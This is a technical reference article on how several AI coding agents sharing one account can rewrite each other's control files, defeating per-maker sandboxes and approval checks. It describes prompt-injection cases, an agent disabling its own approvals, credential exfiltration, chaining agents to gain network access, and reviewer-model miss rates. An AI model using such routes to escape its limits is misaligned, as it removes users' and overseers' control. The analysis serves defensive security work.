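# Why per-agent security perimeters fail when several AI tools share one environment

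## What do several AI tools on one machine share?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands on a user's behalf. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, 90% used one at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Many developers have agents from more than one maker and use them on the same project. The agents then work in a shared environment, meaning the files, user account, local services and credentials that all of them can access. Each maker puts protections around its own agent and that agent's files (a per-agent perimeter), but no maker owns the shared environment.

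### How an agent works and what it loads

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a small one built for teaching and research, with 1,471 lines of code and a central loop of 18 lines. On each pass, the program sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model responds with a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file, search the project or run its tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop until the model signals that the task is finished. The model retains nothing between passes, so the program has to send all the information for the task every time.

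Commercial agents have more tools than Valente's, usually including a shell, a command line that can start any program on the machine. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how companies can find unapproved agents on staff laptops. It defines an agent as any software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A home-made script of a few dozen lines meets that definition as well as a commercial product does, so an inventory of installed products will miss some of the agents on a machine.

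The project folder in which a user allows an agent to work is its workspace. It usually holds a repository, which is a project's files together with the history of their changes. At the start of a session the agent also loads its control files, the files that set what it may do or tell it how to behave. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, went through the documentation of five popular agents and counted eight mechanisms for configuring them from inside a repository. The ones that matter most for security are these:

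- Settings, which can include permissions, such as the commands an agent may run without asking.
- Instruction files, written in ordinary prose, which explain the project and its rules. Their text goes straight into what the model reads.
- Hooks, which are scripts that the agent program runs at fixed moments in its work, for example after an edit.
- Lists of external tools. Agents commonly connect to these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from 2024, and often start the listed tool servers as programs on the user's own machine.

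Saved memory also belongs among the shared resources, although Galster and colleagues do not count it. Some agents keep notes from one session and load them in the next.

Control files differ in how reliably changes to them take effect. A changed instruction file works only if the model follows it, whereas a changed hook is code that the agent program runs regardless of how the model interprets it. Some control files sit in the repository and are copied along with the project, while others sit in the user's home directory and apply to all of that user's projects. Attackers have an interest in both. Canale and Soulis point out that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists discovering an agent's configuration and modifying it.

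Agents from different makers are often set up to load the same control file. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files in 26.3% of them. The two most common file names appeared together in 2,388 repositories, and in 1,722 of those one file simply pointed to the other, so that agents looking for either name would load the same text. Agents also write these files. Of the 106,279 recorded changes to them, 24.5% carried the mark of an AI tool, and the real share is probably higher because many tools leave no mark. An agent that edits a control file is often doing ordinary work that somebody asked for, and a flat ban on such edits would block that work.

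### Prompt injection, approval prompts and sandboxes

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent away from its user's wishes. It can work because the loop puts whatever the agent reads into the same running record as the user's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to treat one part as instructions and the rest as information. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the material can be a file in the repository, an entry in its change history, a bug report or a web page. It can also be the description that comes with an external tool. The security company Snyk reported 392 confirmed cases of injection through tool descriptions in *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026). An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misreading its task, and the same safeguards have to cover both cases.

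One safeguard is the approval prompt, which asks the user before the agent acts. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval. But these prompts can be too frequent. Zhao found that they interrupted between 45% and 57% of an agent's tool calls in controlled tasks, or 13 to 18 questions in a thirty-step job. In logs of 52 real sessions, asking before every change would have interrupted 53% of the calls, and approving familiar commands in advance would still have left 29%. People who face that many questions tend to click through them, and some turn them off. Zhao has reason to emphasize the drawbacks of approval prompts, because the paper presents a system meant to replace most of them, but older research on how people use security software also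 found that they approve prompts without reading them.

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a program can read, write or contact, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If a sandboxed agent tries to write outside its permitted area, the write fails, however persuasive the text that led the agent to try. The permitted area usually includes the workspace, because an agent that can't edit the project is of little use. Zhao observes that agents inside their makers' own sandboxes still change the live project folder. That folder may also hold the control files of other agents working in the same environment, and if the sandbox leaves the whole folder writable, the agent can change those files too.

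### One account, one set of rights

On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls access to files mainly by user account. A program the user starts, including an agent, gets that account's rights unless a sandbox removes some of them. This is convenient because the agent can use the compilers, test programs and logins the developer has already set up, without separate configuration. The same applies to tools the agent starts. Canale and Soulis cite a warning in MCP's own documentation that a local tool server runs with the permissions of the user's account.

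Two agents under one account therefore have the same file permissions. Besides the workspace, they share the home directory, which holds both agents' personal control files and often a developer's keys for remote machines and cloud services. Other credentials are stored in environment variables, named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Zhao lists both the home directory and environment variables among the places an unconfined agent can read. The agents also share local services, which are programs that wait for connections from the same machine, such as databases, tool servers or offline language models. Many of these services accept any local connection without checking which program is connecting.

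### How many developers run several agents

The most direct figure comes from Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain*, which reported in June 2026 that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. The figure is based on anonymised telemetry from nearly 10,000 developer machines, so it doesn't rely on self-reporting. However, Snyk sells security products for this market, and the developers it can measure may not be typical. The figure also counts tools on the same machine whether or not they ever open the same folder.

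Surveys give lower numbers. In Stack Overflow's survey, 69% of respondents described their current work as single-agent, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones. But the question was about coordinating and monitoring agents, so someone who switches between two unconnected tools could reasonably have answered "single". As a rough check, JetBrains found that 39% of developers used the most popular agent and 31% used it as their main tool, which leaves about 8% who used it alongside something they used more. The total share using more than one tool is at least that high, because the 8% leaves out every other combination.

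Among 2,853 repositories that showed signs of agent use, Galster and colleagues found configuration for two tools in 10.3% and for three or more in 1.8%. Another 17.3% had only a general instruction file that several agents can read. These figures can undercount the tools on one machine because they cover only files that developers chose to store with the project, not those in home directories. They can also overcount, since two configurations may belong to two colleagues who each use one agent.

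Running many sessions at once is a related and better documented habit. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 8 of 14 participants reported running three sessions at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users of the company's own agent kept to one workflow at a time, and 28.6% had at some point managed five or more agents at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that in 40.2% of 2,807 repositories, agents had at least two proposed changes open at once. Much of this activity involves several copies of one product, often in separate workspaces. Copies of one product are easier to secure than a mix of products, because their maker knows which control files they all use.

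Software is also making it easier to use agents from different makers together. JetBrains code editors come with four agents in their chat panel and support dozens more. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that six can run as components inside another program, and that one host runs three other makers' agents interchangeably. A developer may therefore have several agents in one project without installing each one separately.

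None of these sources measures how often agents from different makers share one folder under one account. The 43% is probably an upper bound, the share of developers in Snyk's sample for whom this could happen. The agents don't need to run at the same time, because a control file that one agent changes on Monday is still there when another loads it on Thursday.

### Three agents in one repository

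Suppose a developer runs three agents from three makers in one repository, under the same user account. Agent A edits files freely but has no network access. Agent B may use the network, for instance to look up documentation. Agent C runs in the build system, the software that assembles and tests the project after each change, where nobody is present to answer if it asks for approval. This division of labour is realistic enough, since Zhao describes developers who give design to one agent, programming to another and tests to a third.

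Suppose also that the build system runs on the developer's own machine, and that each maker has stopped its agent from changing its own control files but has added no other limit on files. The agents' access then looks like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project source files | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| A's control files | read | read, write | read, write |
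| B's control files | read, write | read | read, write |
| C's control files | read, write | read, write | read |
| Saved credentials in the home directory | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Local services | no access | read, write | read, write |
| Internet | no access | read, write | build servers only |

Each agent is barred from changing its own control files but can change the other two agents'. A cannot send anything over the network, but B can, and A can edit B's control files. If B then acted on A's edits, it would be a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

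The build system could instead run on a separate server, and C would then lose access to the developer's home directory and local services. But C would still receive the repository's control files with every copy of the project, including any changes to them that A or B had made and the developer had accepted.

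## What does each tool's own perimeter protect?

A per-agent perimeter usually has three layers. The model may refuse a harmful request. The agent program may wait for approval from the user or a second model before it acts. A sandbox may block the action at the operating-system level, whatever the model or the user decided. The coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, have all three layers but protect their control files differently.

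### Which layers rest on code

Training teaches a model to refuse some requests and to distrust instructions that turn up in files or web pages. This works most of the time. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The model has much less evidence that an instruction is harmful when it comes from its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

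Instruction files also work through the model, so a line telling the agent not to change its settings doesn't prevent it from doing so. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, the program around the model controls what Claude may do, regardless of its instructions.

In the second layer, the agent program compares each action with a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks someone else to decide. A rule that blocks outright needs no judgement from anyone, but the program often has to work out what a command will do from its text, and it can get this wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code's check for dangerous deletions can miss some commands and doesn't replace an operating-system control.

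Users used to answer approval requests themselves, but both makers now offer a model that can do it for them. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the actions the agent requests. It doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. In Codex the reviewer is optional. According to a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it reviews only requests that would need approval anyway, and an action doesn't run if the review fails or times out. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review.

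The third layer is the sandbox, for which both products use the sandboxing facilities of macOS and Linux. The operating system can block a write or connection without interpreting the command, and the same limits apply to any programs the command starts. Because the limits apply to programs the agent starts and don't change file permissions, they don't cover a program the user starts separately.

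| Layer | What decides | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | the model | the model |
| Fixed permission rule | a rule written in advance | the agent program |
| Approval prompt | the user | the agent program |
| Automatic review | a second model | the agent program |
| Sandbox | a rule written in advance | the operating system |

The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Some legitimate commands can't run inside a sandbox, so both products can run a command outside it once someone has approved. Anthropic's engineering post acknowledges that in Claude Code, a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can release a command from the sandbox. Users can turn this exception off, but then some commands will fail.

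### How agents lost the right to edit their own settings

Early agents could often edit the files that held their own permissions. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that prompt injection could lead GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, to change its own settings and switch off user approval for later actions. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) summarises the finding. The CVE Program's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, under the title *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft published the entry on 12 August 2025 with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and the version of Visual Studio 2022 that contains the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment the next day that recorded no exploitation. The entry mentions only command injection, but *CVE-2025-53773*,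 a summary by the security company Wiz, connects the number to the settings file.

The separation between the first two layers failed. The approval rule was code, but the agent could write to the file that contained it, so anyone who got past the model could also remove the rule.

A fix on the Copilot side came with a new version of Visual Studio Code on 11 September 2025. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now has to ask before it edits certain files. By default, these are files in common system folders, files outside the workspace, and files whose names begin with a dot, which by convention are mostly configuration files. The dot pattern also catches configuration files that nobody thought to list. But the fix relies on an approval prompt, which a user can click through.

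Other makers made similar changes, and in late September Willison wrote that sensible agents had locked down their ability to modify their own settings. A change to the Codex source code made the agent's settings directory read-only "in preparation for" letting projects carry their own Codex settings. Anthropic had a related problem with settings that arrive inside a project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of project code running before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and it changed Claude Code to not read a project's settings until the user agrees.

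### Codex: a writable workspace with a few locked directories

By default, Codex on a developer's own machine can write to the workspace and temporary directories but has no network access. As of June 2026, it requires approval before editing anything elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. Three directories in the workspace are read-only, along with everything under them: those for version-control data, Codex's own settings, and agents' files in general.

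Version-control data matters here because, besides the project's history, it can include scripts that the version-control program runs automatically, for example whenever someone saves a change to the history. An agent that could write such a script could have it run later, outside the sandbox. The tests that accompany the source change check that the operating system blocks writes both to such a script and to Codex's own settings file.

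A read-only rule blocks useful writes along with harmful ones. Since the Codex change that locked the version-control data, for example, the agent can no longer record finished work in the project's history without asking, although this is one of the most routine steps in programming. Every directory added to the list would cause similar inconvenience, which is probably one reason the list is so short, though OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

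Users can add to the list. OpenAI's *Permissions*, in a copy from July 2026, describes named profiles, then still in beta, that let a user make more directories read-only or block access to them entirely. A profile built on the standard one keeps Codex's settings directory locked unless the user explicitly unlocks it. The same page advises care with writes to scripts, build steps, start-up files and shared directories, because other tools or people may later run those files outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore doesn't present its short list as complete. It locks the files that most directly affect Codex and leaves the rest to the user, who knows what else runs on the machine.

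On a Mac, Codex does not run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy. Its full-access option, which OpenAI labels as not recommended, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

### Claude Code: a longer list and a softer lock

Claude Code protects many more files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in a copy from September 2026, lists ten directories and 37 file names. As in Codex, they include version-control data and the tool's own settings. The list also covers the settings of two families of code editors, the start-up files of the command line, and configuration for package managers, build tools and development containers. The stated purpose is to prevent accidental damage to the repository and to Claude's own configuration. Other programs load or run most of the files on the list. A command-line start-up file, for instance, runs each time the user opens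 a terminal.

By November 2026 the list had grown to include the local copy of any settings that an organisation manages centrally, configuration files the user names when starting a session, and directories from which Claude Code reloads code while running. Several of these additions protect files that exist only because the product has gained features, so someone has to revise the list as the product changes. The list also exempts what the agent needs to write in ordinary work, such as its plans and notes.

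Such a list is a deny-list, a rule that permits everything except the items named. Codex's three directories are one as well. The two products differ in what happens when the agent tries to write to a listed file. In Codex the operating system refuses. Claude Code treats the attempt as a question, and the answer depends on the permission mode the session is in. As of September 2026:

- In manual mode, and in the mode that accepts ordinary edits automatically, the user gets a prompt.
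- In auto mode, the reviewing model decides. Planning mode works the same way where auto mode is available, and otherwise prompts the user.
- In a mode meant for unattended scripts, which never asks anything, Claude Code denies the write.
- In a mode that skips permission checks, the write goes through. Anthropic recommends that mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

Users can't skip the prompt by pre-approving writes to protected files in a settings file, because Claude Code checks whether a file is protected before it checks the user's list of permitted actions. The Copilot case shows why this order matters. If a line in a settings file could pre-approve changes to settings files, one successful edit would allow all later ones. A user who wants help with configuration can respond to the prompt by allowing edits to Claude's own settings folder for the rest of the session.

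Anthropic can protect a longer list of files, dozens in all, because an attempt to write to one of them prompts a question instead of a refusal. Developers regularly ask an agent to adjust a package manager or an editor setting, and many would turn the protection off if the operating system refused every such write. The drawback is that the protection depends on whoever answers the question.

Unless users or their organisations choose otherwise, a second model now usually decides whether Claude Code may change a protected file. It does this in auto mode, which in September was the starting mode on three of Anthropic's subscription plans. According to the November documentation, auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. In a restricted type of session, the second model can't make this decision.

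Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox separately. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes it as a boundary around the shell commands that Claude runs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead. Both routes lead to the same files, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other, as a guide from the University of Vermont explains. A team that has set up only the sandbox, or only the rules, has covered only part of what the agent can do. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, whereas Codex on a Mac refuses to run them. Claude Code has a setting that makes it stop as well, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, in a copy from May 2026, recommends it for organisations that treat the sandbox as a security requirement.

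### How far approval can be relied on

Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. When Anthropic added the sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer needed approval. The 84% figure comes from use inside the company, according to a Japanese translation of the October 2025 launch post, and the company's developers may not be typical.

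An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a perfectly attentive user might approve just as often. Anthropic attributes the rate partly to fatigue, based on its wider experience, though it also had a new feature to justify. Its explanation has some support, since experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically about twice as often as new ones. They also interrupt it more often while it is working, which suggests that they have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. Less reassuringly, Microsoft's September 2025 release notes for Visual Studio Code say that users had been turning on blanket approval "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences".

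At Zhao's rate of 13 to 18 prompts per job, users who approve 93% of prompts would refuse about one per job. A request to edit a control file would be one more prompt, and the user would have to recognise it as the one that matters. An 84% cut would leave two or three prompts per job, which a person can reasonably be expected to read. These figures come from different products and tasks, so the calculation is only a rough illustration.

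The 84%, however, measures only how many prompts the sandbox made unnecessary, not how many attacks it stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Together, the two figures support using fixed limits for whatever can be settled in advance and saving approval for the few decisions that need judgement. They don't justify relying on approval alone to stop an agent from changing its own permissions.

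Replacing the user with a model removes the fatigue but introduces different errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports tests of the reviewer, which is meant to block changes to the agent's own permissions, among other things. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, it wrongly stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases in that last group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model. The article gives no separate rate for edits to control files.

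In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. This error is hard to remove because the user often has asked for something close to what the agent is about to do. Anthropic advises that auto mode is better than no checks, but may be worse than approving actions themselves for people who read every prompt carefully. Nobody has published a comparable miss rate for human users, so the number of such people is not yet known.

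## Why do separately protected tools not make a protected whole?

Even if every maker fully stops its agent from changing its own control files without approval, the agents may still be able to change each other's.

### Four conditions out of sixteen

Let P(i) be the control files of agent i, and W(i) everything that agent i can write without approval. A per-agent perimeter ensures that W(i) and P(i) share no files. The whole set is safe only if W(i) and P(j) share no files for every i and j, whether or not they are the same agent. With four agents, that makes 4 × 4 = 16 conditions, and the per-agent perimeters ensure only the four where i and j are the same agent.

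Some of the other 12 may hold anyway. For example, a sandbox that confines an agent to the workspace keeps it away from other agents' control files in the home directory. But a per-agent perimeter doesn't guarantee any of the 12, and neither maker in a pair can easily do so alone. The maker of agent i can restrict what i writes but doesn't decide which files agent j will load, and the maker of j, who knows which files those are, can't control what i writes.

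The gap widens with each agent, because n agents require n² conditions and self-protection meets only n of them. A developer who adds a fifth agent adds nine conditions, and the new agent's own perimeter meets one. Four of the other eight concern what the older agents can write, and the makers of those agents may have released them before the new one existed.

The count may overstate how much the makers protect. A maker may leave instruction files writable for ordinary work, which lets its agent change even its own instructions. However, if two agents load the same file and both treat it as protected, each maker's restriction on its own agent also protects the other agent.

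### Following influence from agent to agent

An influence graph shows how the unmet conditions combine. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from agent i to agent j if i can write something that j loads, that is, if W(i) and P(j) overlap. In the earlier example, agents A, B and C can each write the other two's control files, so the graph has all six possible arrows.

An arrow from A to B means that A can change what B does. B acts with its own permissions, so A can in effect use them. If there is also an arrow from B to C, A can use C's permissions as well. An agent's effective authority is therefore its own authority plus that of every agent it can reach by following arrows. If D(j) is what agent j may do directly, then

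E(i) = the union of D(j) over every agent j that i can reach, including i itself.

| Agent | Direct access | What it gains through the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | project files, saved credentials | local services, internet |
| B | project files, saved credentials, local services, internet | runs with no user present |
| C | project files, saved credentials, local services, build servers | the rest of the internet |

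Each agent also regains a way to change its own control files. Agent A, for example, can influence agent B, which can write to A's files. Self-protection therefore meets its conditions only for single steps. In September 2025 Johann Rehberger named this type of problem cross-agent privilege escalation, and Willison noted that it undoes the protection agents had gained by locking their own settings.

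Removing one arrow may not help. If A could no longer write B's control files, it could still reach B through C. Cutting A off from B would require removing the direct arrow and one of the two arrows on the route through C. With four agents and every arrow present, each agent can reach any other by five routes that don't visit an agent twice.

The graph is an upper bound on influence, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible. For example, the receiving model may ignore a changed instruction file. Some arrows also matter less than others. B already has all of A's access, so an arrow from B to A gives B no new permissions. It can still let a bad change survive in A's files after someone has cleaned up B's.

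Other software has rules that prevent anyone from using influence to gain authority. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), a study of permission prompts in coding agents, cites Kubernetes, a system for running containers, where users can create a role only with permissions they already hold. In coding agents, according to the study, the right to answer a prompt implicitly includes the right to change policy.

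### The confused deputy

The idea of a program misusing its authority for someone else long predates AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers gave the company's compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over it, and the billing information was lost.

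The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers granted the new permission. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

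Installing a second agent can have the same effect. Letting agent A edit project files may be reasonable until agent B is installed and loads some of them as control files. Neither maker has changed its product, and a review of either product alone might find nothing wrong.

Hardy also considered having the compiler check for the names of sensitive files. But the directory held other sensitive files besides the billing file, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The operating system's rules for opening a file were growing in a similar way, and needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down. Adding a permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, while new restrictions broke legitimate programs.

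In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardy's analysis to a single coding agent. The agent takes direction from the person who installed it and from whatever outside text or tool description it read last. With several agents, a peer's edits become another source of direction. When B loads its control file, the file doesn't normally show whether the user, B or A wrote a given line. B then acts on that line with permissions that A lacks.

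This is possible because of ambient authority, the power a program has because of who runs it, without presenting a specific grant. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the credentials and permissions automatically available where a program runs. When A writes to B's control file, the operating system checks only the account's rights and any sandbox limits, not which task the write serves. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise a particular use of it.

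*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of risks in AI-assisted programming, notes that sandboxes may protect the local machine without stopping an agent from misusing remote services to which it has valid credentials. The survey also cites a review that found that isolation, access control and network limits had been studied separately, under different assumptions about the attacker. This makes it easier to overlook problems that arise when the controls are used together.

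### Can anyone check a whole set of permissions?

The table of agents and files in the first part of this reference is a small access matrix, a standard way to describe permissions. Each row represents an active program or user, each column represents an object, and each cell lists the permitted actions, or rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added rules for changing the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, performs a series of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a row or column.

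Their safety question was whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't already have it. They advised removing reliable users from the matrix first, because a user who may grant a right can always do so, which would make the answer trivial. The definition of W(i) leaves out approved writes for a similar reason.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every possible system. Their proof uses a permission system to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's memory becomes a row in the matrix, and the rights in the matrix record the cell's contents and the machine's current state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict this for all machines. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman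 Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither is in this proof.

Harrison and colleagues stressed that the result doesn't rule out checking a particular system, or even a whole class of systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though that restriction excludes even a simple model of Unix, where creating a file takes two. If commands can't create anything new, the question can always be answered, but answering it may take impractically long.

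A more useful answer came from restricting the rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, and offered a model in which the interactions are manageable. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, developed it further. Their take-grant model draws permissions as a graph and allows four kinds of change:

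- Take: if one party has the "take" right over another, it can acquire any right the other holds.
- Grant: a party with the "grant" right over another can pass on rights of its own.
- Create: a party can add a new object and hold rights over it.
- Remove: a party can give up rights it holds.

With these rules, checking for a leak takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if the parties can create unlimited new objects. But the model is less expressive because the rules are fixed.

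An arrow from agent A to agent B in the influence graph is close to a "take" right. A may be able to get B to use B's network access, though A doesn't acquire that access itself. For a fixed set of agents and files, a simple search finds everything each agent can reach, almost instantly even on a laptop. Filling in the graph is harder, because someone has to know what each agent can write and what each one loads, and both can change with a new release or a changed setting. Agents that start other agents or tool servers also add points to the graph while they work.

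### A rule about trust instead of pairs

The access matrix records who may do what, but not how far anyone trusts the information involved. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, addresses this problem. One of its diagrams shows a program altering an object, which changes the behaviour of another program that uses it. An arrow in the influence graph represents this same effect. Biba distinguished direct tampering from indirect tampering, in which a program harms itself by relying on something a malicious program has supplied. A system can detect direct tampering by looking only at the program and the object it is changing, but to detect indirect tampering it has to know where the information came from and how it got there.

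Biba's strict integrity rule gives every program and object a level of trust. A program may read only objects at its own level or higher, and may modify only objects at its own level or lower. Suppose information passes from object o₁ through a series of programs and objects to object oₙ. Each program reads from a level at least as high as its own and writes to one no higher, so the level can stay the same or fall at each step but never rise. Therefore

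level(oₙ) ≤ level(o₁),

however many programs lie between them. If control files have a high level and web pages a low one, nothing from a web page can reach a control file through any chain of agents.

Coding work would be difficult under this rule. An agent that reads a stranger's bug report would need a low level, so it couldn't edit trusted source code. Biba described a variant in which a program's level drops when it reads something less trusted, and called its behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could lose access to files it needed and recover only by restarting. Hegelich and colleagues found a similar problem in a small test on coding work, where a simple lock triggered by untrusted material rejected 83.3% of harmless workflows that began from a reported issue.

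In another variant, which Biba called the ring policy, programs may read anything but may modify only objects at their own level or lower. If all agents had a lower level than all control files, this rule would meet all 16 conditions without a separate agreement between each pair of makers. It would leave source code exposed to bad information, and users would have to approve legitimate configuration changes by some other route. Something outside the agents would also have to enforce the rule. Ordinary file permissions don't do this well because users can change them, and Biba concluded that such access lists couldn't support a comparable guarantee against indirect tampering.

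### When secure parts make an insecure system

McCullough (1988) reached a similar conclusion in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* about systems meant to stop secret activity from affecting what an ordinary user sees. Two systems that each meet this requirement may violate it once someone connects them.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example. A machine counts its secret inputs and outputs, then publicly reports whether the total is odd or even. An observer learns nothing about the secret inputs, because the machine may have produced an extra secret output that changed the total. A second machine works in almost the same way and is just as safe on its own.

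When the two machines are connected so that each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, both count every message that passes between them. If no secret input arrives from outside, their totals match and they make the same announcement. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that at least one secret input came from outside. Each machine's protection had depended on outputs the observer couldn't account for, and the connection removed that uncertainty.

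This example shows that certifying each part separately isn't enough to certify the whole. It doesn't directly prove anything about coding agents, because it concerns secrecy and the problem with control files is integrity. But *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) cites McCullough's paper in arguing that approving an AI agent's actions one at a time has the same weakness as certifying parts separately.

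Some security properties do survive when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter requirement called restrictiveness and proves that systems which meet it still meet it when joined. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves that the weaker property, non-interference, also survives if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends out can come back to affect it. This partly carries over to the influence graph. Without loops, no agent could change its own control files through a peer, but A could still influence B if an arrow pointed from A to B.

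This problem arose in practice in networks of military and government computers. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) considers networks in which each computer is approved to handle certain classes of data. An attacker may be able to move data through several computers to someone who shouldn't have it, defeating only computers too weak to be trusted with the whole transfer on their own. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding such routes, but the algorithm needs a description of the whole network.

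In an experiment on coding agents, Hegelich and colleagues simulated 12 attacks, each with five stages. An idealised policy that checked each action separately missed four. Their own system, which records where information in the shared workspace came from, stopped all 12 and blocked none of 12 harmless workflows. They designed both the system and the tests, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform against real attacks. The four misses are more informative, because even an idealised policy failed to detect attacks made up of individually acceptable steps.

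### Were programs under one account ever separate?

One objection is that this isn't new, since programs under one user account have long been able to change each other's settings. Harrison and colleagues noted in 1976 that Unix distinguished only between a file's owner and everyone else. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the isolation of running programs to early shared computers, but that isolation mainly separated their memory and still let them exchange results through files. On this view, coding agents haven't broken a boundary, because the operating system never put one between the settings of programs under the same account.

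For an agent with no sandbox and no approval prompts, the objection is largely correct. Such an agent can already do nearly everything the account can, so influencing a peer adds little. The influence graph matters when at least one agent has less authority than the account. This is common because makers now sell agents with sandboxes and approval rules, and users choose settings assuming these work. A developer who denies A network access has created a boundary inside the account, even though the operating system didn't create one between programs by default.

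Agents also use the account's existing permissions differently than fixed programs do. A compiler could rewrite an editor's settings, but normally only if a programmer had written code to do so. A coding agent chooses its actions as it works, partly based on text from strangers, and it routinely edits configuration. So a permission that was mostly harmless when fixed programs held it can become a practical risk.

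### Would a competent model refuse?

Better models make it less likely that an agent will make a harmful edit or act on one made by a peer, but they don't rule it out. In the benchmark described earlier, an attacker with 100 adaptive attempts still succeeded at least 5% of the time. With several agents, an attacker may need only one of them to fail. If three agents each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Real agents don't fail independently, and the benchmark didn't measure edits to control files, so this calculation only illustrates how the risk can add up.

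Each model also processes only part of the chain. A change to B's configuration may look like routine work to A's model, especially if the user has asked for similar changes before. B's model may then read the new text in a file that it normally treats as guidance from its user. If the change is to B's settings or hooks, B's model may have no chance to refuse it.

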